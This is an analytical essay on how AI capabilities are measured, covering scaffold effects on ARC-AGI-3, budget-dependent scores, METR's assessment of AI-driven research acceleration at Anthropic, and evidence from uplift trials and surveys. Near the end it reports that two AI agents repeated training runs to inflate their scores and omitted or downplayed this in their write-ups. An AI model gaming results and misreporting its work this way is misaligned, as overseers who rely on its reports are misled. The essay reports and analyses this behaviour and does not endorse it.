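ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000.

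The scaffold also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, every setting from none to maximum scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Although the model reasoned more per move at maximum effort, that run was the cheapest on the standard setup, while the low-effort run cost about $38,000. An evaluator who tested only the standard setup at low effort would have missed more than 80 points of performance and paid twice as much.

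ARC Prize's *Results* lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that this score also needed the adapter. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for declaring an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. The criticism is partly right, because comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% compares two setups as well as two models. But on the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is roughly 60% of the apparent jump. The adapter also contains no solutions to the games. It lets the model keep its own thoughts, while the standard setup, which is also a scaffold, discards them.

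### Which score answers which policy question

An official who wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do for a customer should look at the 100% score, because OpenAI's products retain the model's reasoning and compact long conversations. Capability thresholds should use that score too. If the games stood for a dangerous ability, a rule that took effect at 80% would miss the model if it were tested on the standard setup, even though users could get the higher performance by turning on ordinary settings.

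Even the adapter may be too restrictive for a threshold. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold where it could write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with those of its human testers, who had no such tools. That is sensible when comparing the model's own ability with people's, but a threshold should use joint performance because an attacker will have tools.

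The standard setup is now better than the adapter setup for tracking progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, while the adapter score rose from 99.9% to 100%, the maximum. A deliberately bare test can still distinguish between models after a more realistic one has saturated.

Ranking companies is harder because the order depends on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but its best listed score of 97.7% is behind Astra's 100%. An official choosing between them would have to decide whether to buy the model that performs better with a bare interface or the one that performs slightly better with its maker's software. If the work consisted of puzzle games, most buyers would want the second.

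Better elicitation can correct a score that understates what a model can do on a test, but the corrected score may still overstate how well the model does everyday work. ARC Prize says that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and closed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes users complaining of faults in the model even though it scored 100%.

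ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web browsing test. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from near zero to 0.58. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that on a hard enough benchmark, a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. If so, scaffolds matter most when comparing models of similar ability, which is also where officials are most likely to see a tie.

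Weak elicitation is also common in the research that officials read. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also cites an audit of 4,766 evaluation papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, who found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

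### Two models that tie at one dollar

Testing at a single budget can hide a difference in ability between two models. In a hypothetical example, models A and B each attempt 100 automatically graded programming tasks. With a limit of $1 per task, both solve 40. At $10, A solves 43 and B solves 60. At $100, A solves 45 and B solves 80, because B uses the extra money to test and repair its work, while A mostly repeats its mistakes.

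A launch table based on the $1 limit would show no progress from A to B, even though B is more useful in practice at a higher limit. If a company that has run both models at $1 raises the limit to $100 for the 60 tasks that failed, it spends at most $5,940 more per model. A solves five more tasks, at up to $1,188 each, and B solves 40 more, at up to about $149 each. If a programmer would charge $500 per task, the extra spending saves money with B and loses money with A.

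For now, a student who spends $1 per task doesn't benefit from the difference. If the cost of running models fell tenfold each year, after two years B would score 80% at $1 per task, while A would still score 45%. Scores at the high end of the curve would then preview what ordinary users will have.

A score can also overstate what customers will get. If B's developer advertised 80% without mentioning the $100, most customers would get 40%. A buyer with no automatic check would also have to find the correct solutions by hand, which could easily cost more than the model.

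### Whether hidden ability can be disproved

If an evaluator can always blame a low score on too small a budget, it seems that no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. This is a real problem when the budget is unlimited. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem with each $1 attempt, the attempts are independent, and the model can recognise a success. With $100, it has a 9.5% chance of solving the problem at least once. With $10,000, it is almost certain to. By that standard, nearly every model has nearly every ability, so having an ability no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

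The remedy is to state the budget and the scaffold before the test. A claim such as "B solves at least 70% of these tasks for $100 each in this scaffold" can then be proved wrong. The claim that larger budgets will bring out hidden medical ability in the UK institute's scaffold could also be tested, and it was wrong on HealthBench. Outsiders can check such claims only if developers disclose their test conditions, including the budget.

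A defender of the claim could still say that another scaffold would have done better. McFadyen and colleagues leave that possibility open for HealthBench, and on ARC-AGI-3 another scaffold did do better. Chollet's rule is a reasonable limit on this defense because it counts general features that any customer can use but excludes software written for the particular test. The rule suits comparisons between models better than tests for danger, because an attacker can write special software.

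Tests for dangerous abilities should use a budget that a plausible attacker could afford, and large token counts are cheaper than they sound. All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at the limit of 50 million tokens, which would cost between $250 and $1,500 at GPT-5.5's launch prices of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. A regulator can't prove that a model would fail with a larger budget, but can require the evaluator to report whether the score was still rising at the limit.

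The objection that scores at high budgets reveal little about what ordinary users will get is stronger. *OpenGCUA* (2026) recomputed scores on a test of operating a computer under various spending limits, giving no credit for tasks that cost more than the limit. It concludes that models with lower final scores can be the better choice when money or time is short. In a similar comparison, *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra gave the best score for any given amount of time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were among the best choices for a given amount of money. The score at $100 is irrelevant to someone who wants a form filled in for a few cents. Officials estimating how many people could misuse a model also need scores at low budgets, because far more people can afford a $1 attack than a $1,000 one.

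## Unreleased models and the METR assessment of Anthropic

Even a well-funded evaluator with a good scaffold can test only the models it has access to. Outsiders usually get a model at launch or shortly before, and by then its developer may already be using a stronger one. Public scores therefore reflect the models that the leading companies had some months earlier.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, and the other two finished by October. Anthropic had released none of them when METR described them on November 5, so anyone relying on launch tables would have been at least three months behind Anthropic's engineers.

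An internal model isn't always a preview of the next product, though. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 could be highly specialized for internal tasks. Anthropic might also consider it too dangerous to release, or might withhold it to avoid helping competitors. An official who used internal scores to forecast what the public will soon have could overestimate it.

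AI companies sometimes give outsiders access to internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In that pilot, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. In a later project at Anthropic alone, METR studied how fast the models were improving.

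### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from August 12 to October 29. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. METR warns that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly accelerates AI development.

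METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and records of what the agents spent on them. It also saw data on training compute, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, and the cost of running AI agents. Its staff read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive to share.

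METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. METR relies on donations, so its income doesn't depend on pleasing Anthropic, but it needs AI companies to cooperate to do this kind of work.

### Growth on Anthropic's capability index

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI can include models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it may also give more weight to coding and agentic tasks.

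METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier rate, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4, which would mean about 17 months of progress in a year. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's series could be the better guide to real ability.

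These explanations have opposite implications. Either way, an official who wants to know how fast AI in general is improving shouldn't use the 1.9 figure, because it describes only one company. A developer that starts behind its rivals can double its own pace while it catches up, without the best available AI improving any faster.

The ratio also depends on the shape of the curve the index assumes, so the same benchmark results could yield a larger or smaller speed-up with a different curve.

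METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up, because progress in AI depends heavily on growing compute and research usually brings diminishing returns. A marked speed-up would therefore probably require a large increase in something else. The team still disagrees, but most who worked on the project now believe that the pace has roughly doubled.

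### The Mythos Preview jump

Before METR's assessment, the best evidence of a speed-up came from a single model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the new model, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months.

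The post's estimate of how much progress sped up depends on where the analyst splits the data. With the split at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The ratio more than doubles because the trend line after Opus 4.6 covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

The next model, Opus 4.7, added to the doubt by giving sceptics a reason to see Mythos Preview as an exception. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its best models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, within the margin of error. But Opus 4.7 was also weaker than Mythos Preview, so its result doesn't show that Anthropic's best models had stopped improving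 quickly.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two other reasons for doubt. Leaks indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If Anthropic spent an unusual amount of compute on it, progress might slow again with later models. Anthropic might also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make them score higher on its own index than on Epoch AI's.

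Comparisons with other companies' models made the jump look smaller. Another analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, puts Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks. On cybersecurity tests it essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its best result was on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead, but memorized solutions may have helped. These results are compatible with Anthropic's five months, because a company that has been behind can be five months ahead of its own trend and only a month or two ahead of the industry's.

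The same data could be explained in two ways. Either Anthropic had made a single jump and then continued at its old rate, or its rate of progress had risen and would stay high. Suppose the old rate was 14 points a year. If it continued after October 2025, with a single six-point jump in April 2026, the index would have gained 13 points by the end of April. If the rate had instead doubled in October, the gain would be 14 points, which is too close to 13 to tell the two apart. By October 2026, however, the gain would be 20 points with the single jump and 28 with the doubled rate.

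Later models could settle the question, but Anthropic had not yet released many of them. Mowshowitz always doubted the single-jump account, though he thinks it was a valid reading of the public models. He believes the internal models rule it out.

METR's estimate of 1.9 was also higher than the speed-up of 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR explained that its estimate included new, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and would not convince a sceptic. Several later models stayed above the old trend, which is more useful evidence because it makes it harder to attribute the speed-up to one unusually large model.

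Mowshowitz's conclusion is still a little too strong. The new evidence comes from a few models that one company trained within about four months and measured itself. Repeating the exercise with other developers could also exaggerate progress if an analyst dates released models by their launch and internal models by the end of training. If models usually reach the public four months after training, this method places the newest results four months too early relative to the others. A year of ordinary progress then appears to take eight months, so an unchanged trend looks 1.5 times as fast.

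Epoch AI, which found acceleration on three of four measures using public data, also warns that progress can look faster than it is if developers simply release models more often. One of its checks draws a straight line from each record-breaking model to the next, so that the number of releases matters less.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If a company triples its training compute every year, the added compute contributes to progress each year, but it can't explain why the pace of progress doubled unless compute started growing even faster. The finding weakens the theory that Anthropic merely brought future gains forward by spending more.

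Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's share seems to have grown since. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though METR found them hard to interpret.

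If the pace is now 2.0 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2.0 divided by 1.2). A company whose pace has doubled could therefore truthfully say that AI alone has not yet doubled its pace.

How long the acceleration is likely to last depends on its cause. Extra compute costs money and requires chips, so a speed-up that depends on it tends to end when the spending stops growing. AI that improves AI research could keep the acceleration going, because each better model helps build the next. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers for now and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that this would change soon.

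METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and compute that would stop further progress within 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. METR says it isn't confident in this assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily because a program can check the answers. If models improve faster on these tasks than on work that requires judgment, the index overstates the general improvement. METR later found that models did poorly at designing new evaluations, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

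A slow comparison period may also inflate the speed-up. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was slower than one would normally expect. If the index now rises by 26 points a year and used to rise by 14, the speed-up is about 1.9. If a normal rate would have been 16 points a year, the same models would represent a speed-up of only about 1.6.

Other evidence suggests that METR's figure is too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, so an average over the year since October 2025 would understate the current pace. Anthropic may also automate more of its research, which would speed up progress further. And METR found evidence that growth on the AECI, an index built to keep measuring progress after single benchmarks saturate, has sometimes understated the growth of AI's effects in the real world.

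Nobody knows how large these errors are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 is a better summary for an official than the figure of 1.9. Even the bottom of that range would mean almost 16 months of progress at the earlier pace in a single year.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already checked Anthropic's public statements about internal progress. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and one section covers models that automate research and development. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

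METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A more basic problem was that Anthropic focused on full automation and did not properly consider that AI could speed up research substantially before it replaces any researcher.

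METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Outsiders could tell that the conclusion was correct despite the poor argument because the model had by then been in public use for months, but they can't check claims about an internal model this way.

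METR then wrote *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated review notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The timing limited the value of both reviews, because METR published them on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that they did not cover.

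The next risk report, published in August, described the situation as of July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes the report's public claims that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR could compare this with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

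The public wording was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate is correct. But a reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, well below what Anthropic considered most likely. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

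In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a model can cross a warning threshold without being dangerous yet. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

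### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR delivered a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

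Outsiders can therefore read METR's estimate of growth on the index, but can't check much of the evidence behind its broader conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. In the pilot with four companies earlier in the year, by contrast, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

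Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, since METR says some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions were redacted. But METR also says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. Because informative evidence can widen a range as well as narrow it, the redactions are a reason for more uncertainty rather than a higher figure.

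Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

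This is a good argument for hiding training methods but a weaker one for hiding summary figures, because competitors can learn little from a growth rate about how to achieve it. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration, some of which could probably have been published without revealing how Anthropic does its research.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast. The same news also makes regulation more likely, and it came less than two months after the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. McCandlish described the redactions as a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing, and said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks of how fast its models were improving.

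## What evidence from real use can show

METR's published case for acceleration at Anthropic rests largely on an index of benchmark scores. Showing that practical gains have outrun scores requires evidence from people's actual work, such as a controlled uplift study, a staff survey, a count of output, or figures on revenue and usage. All of these can mislead, sometimes by more than the gain they are meant to measure.

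### Trials with and without AI

The best-known uplift trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI made people slower. METR recruited 16 programmers who had each worked on a large open-source project for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks before the flip, producing more code or splitting one job into several could not increase the measured benefit of AI. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

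The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR also asked economists and machine learning experts for forecasts, and they had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown is now a historical result, since those models are many generations old, and it was specific to its setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the programmers already knew the projects well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did one complex task, and estimates that AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide interval. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects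 in the METR trial remains relevant, because much of the later evidence for AI's usefulness is self-reported.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, published in February 2026, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

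METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks, and one said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of a speed-up. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Over all ten, AI cuts her work from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also thinks selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, so the true saving may be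 smaller than in this example.

The refusals are weaker evidence of usefulness than they look. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people another reason not to take part. The first trial also showed that programmers can be slower with AI and still believe it saves time. Some participants said they took on different kinds of work when they had AI. The programmer in the example might never have done the two 20-hour jobs by hand, in which case AI didn't save her 36 hours.

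A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI, and a single task with a measurable running time is close to being a benchmark itself. But it compares a new model directly with an older one, which is the comparison needed to test a claim that the new model is more useful than its scores suggest.

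### Asking the staff

Surveys are easy to run and can cover work that no experiment could, but respondents have to imagine how their month would have gone without AI. At Anthropic, the estimates have risen quickly. In an early survey, staff reported a productivity boost of 50%. By Todd's account, the median researcher reported a doubling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, the median answer was a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. By October, staff using the best internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold, which The Indian Express notes was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

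METR treated the twelvefold answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, it said that people had put little effort into answering informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that one person's gain is not the same as a company's. The second reason matters even if the answers are honest. If a researcher becomes 12 times as fast at tasks that used to fill half her time, and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes 54% as long as before, so she is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

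The programmers in METR's first trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the answers by the same factor would reduce 12 to 8, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff, who have much better tools, make the same error, a smaller one or a larger one.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to the earlier fourfold figure, which would imply a radical situation if true. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering, and to say so if the company considered the survey low effort. This would take Anthropic almost no effort and reveal no training methods.

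The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed increases more than value when AI makes minor jobs much quicker. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, even though the project barely needed one. Anthropic's March poll partly dealt with this by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

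Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident both were overstating their gains. Another of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

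### Eight times as much code

Counting output avoids relying on impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they had before 2025. Anthropic adds that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid such counts because AI can write longer code that does the same thing.

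Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what the eightfold figure might imply. Kwa starts from the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes the amount of other work, such as planning experiments, hasn't changed. If code increases eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. AI is then as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because extra code adds less and less without more ideas to go with it.

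The formula assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work. Changing this assumption makes little difference, because the size of the speed-up in coding and the share of time spent on it almost offset each other. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will shift towards other work and spend only 17% of their time coding, so each hour of coding must have become about 23 times as productive for the total to rise eightfold. If code is a good replacement, they will spend 83% of their time coding, and each hour need be only 4.8 times as productive for the same rise.

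Other assumptions matter more. The last two rows of the table show what Kwa's basic formula gives with a lower coding share and after accounting for a colleague's objection.

| Assumption | Gain in research output per researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Basic model, half of time spent coding | 2.83 |
| Code is a poor replacement for other work | 2.75 |
| Code is a good replacement for other work | 2.91 |
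| AI speeds up important code less than minor code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| Basic model, a third of time spent coding | 2.00 |
| Basic model, AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless | about 1.6 |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's first trial, in which ten programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Code per person has since risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code and newer models didn't seem much wordier. But Kwa concedes that researchers now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, perhaps partly because it is fun. On the other hand, the basic result of 2.83 is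 calculated as if AI helped only with code. It would rise to 3.22 if AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the first trial, found a doubling plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is nearer 2.5 times, which is too small to support Kwa's argument. The table supports Rush on this point. Kwa's result changes little when the assumption economists would worry about most is varied, but allowing for fairly ordinary doubts about the code itself, or about the share of their time researchers used to spend on it, lowers the result to two or below.

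AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the speed of progress grows with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast, progress is 1.77 times as fast, which is compatible with METR's later estimate of 1.9 from all causes. If they work twelve times as fast, progress is almost four times as fast, which is above the upper figure of three that METR considers plausible. It is therefore hard to accept both the self-reports and METR's estimate at face value. This doesn't disprove the self-reports, because the exponent is a guess and progress may take a while to catch up with a new internal model.

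### Revenue and usage

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies are unlikely to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. By his count, the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In spring 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

This apparent acceleration could occur without any company growing faster than before. In an invented example, one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd thinks something like this may have happened, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. A shortage of compute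 can also hold revenue down when demand is rising, and competition can push prices well below what a model is worth to its users. Revenue is also of little use for judging danger, since a model could make a few criminals much more effective without visibly affecting sales.

Usage figures are easier to inflate, because an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said that token use by agents inside the company had grown about 22-fold in six months. It added, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, that such metrics "do not measure research progress on their own".

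Usage data are more informative when someone checks whether the work succeeded. Anthropic did this with two million conversations and transcripts from November 2025 and found that Claude failed more often at more complex work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company then roughly halved its estimate of how much AI would raise productivity.

### Research projects that agents ran alone

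Two tests in 2026 found that AI could not complete a research project. It should have been able to if it had become much better at research than its scores suggest.

In the first, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The paper's technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from the paper's technique, but its method made training slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs that Epoch AI ruled out. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

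Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A company that relied on its agents' summaries to count successful experiments would therefore count too many.

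Newer models did better, though they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It still fell short of the paper's result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader task. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question, six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' results as they would conference submissions, and rejected both with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

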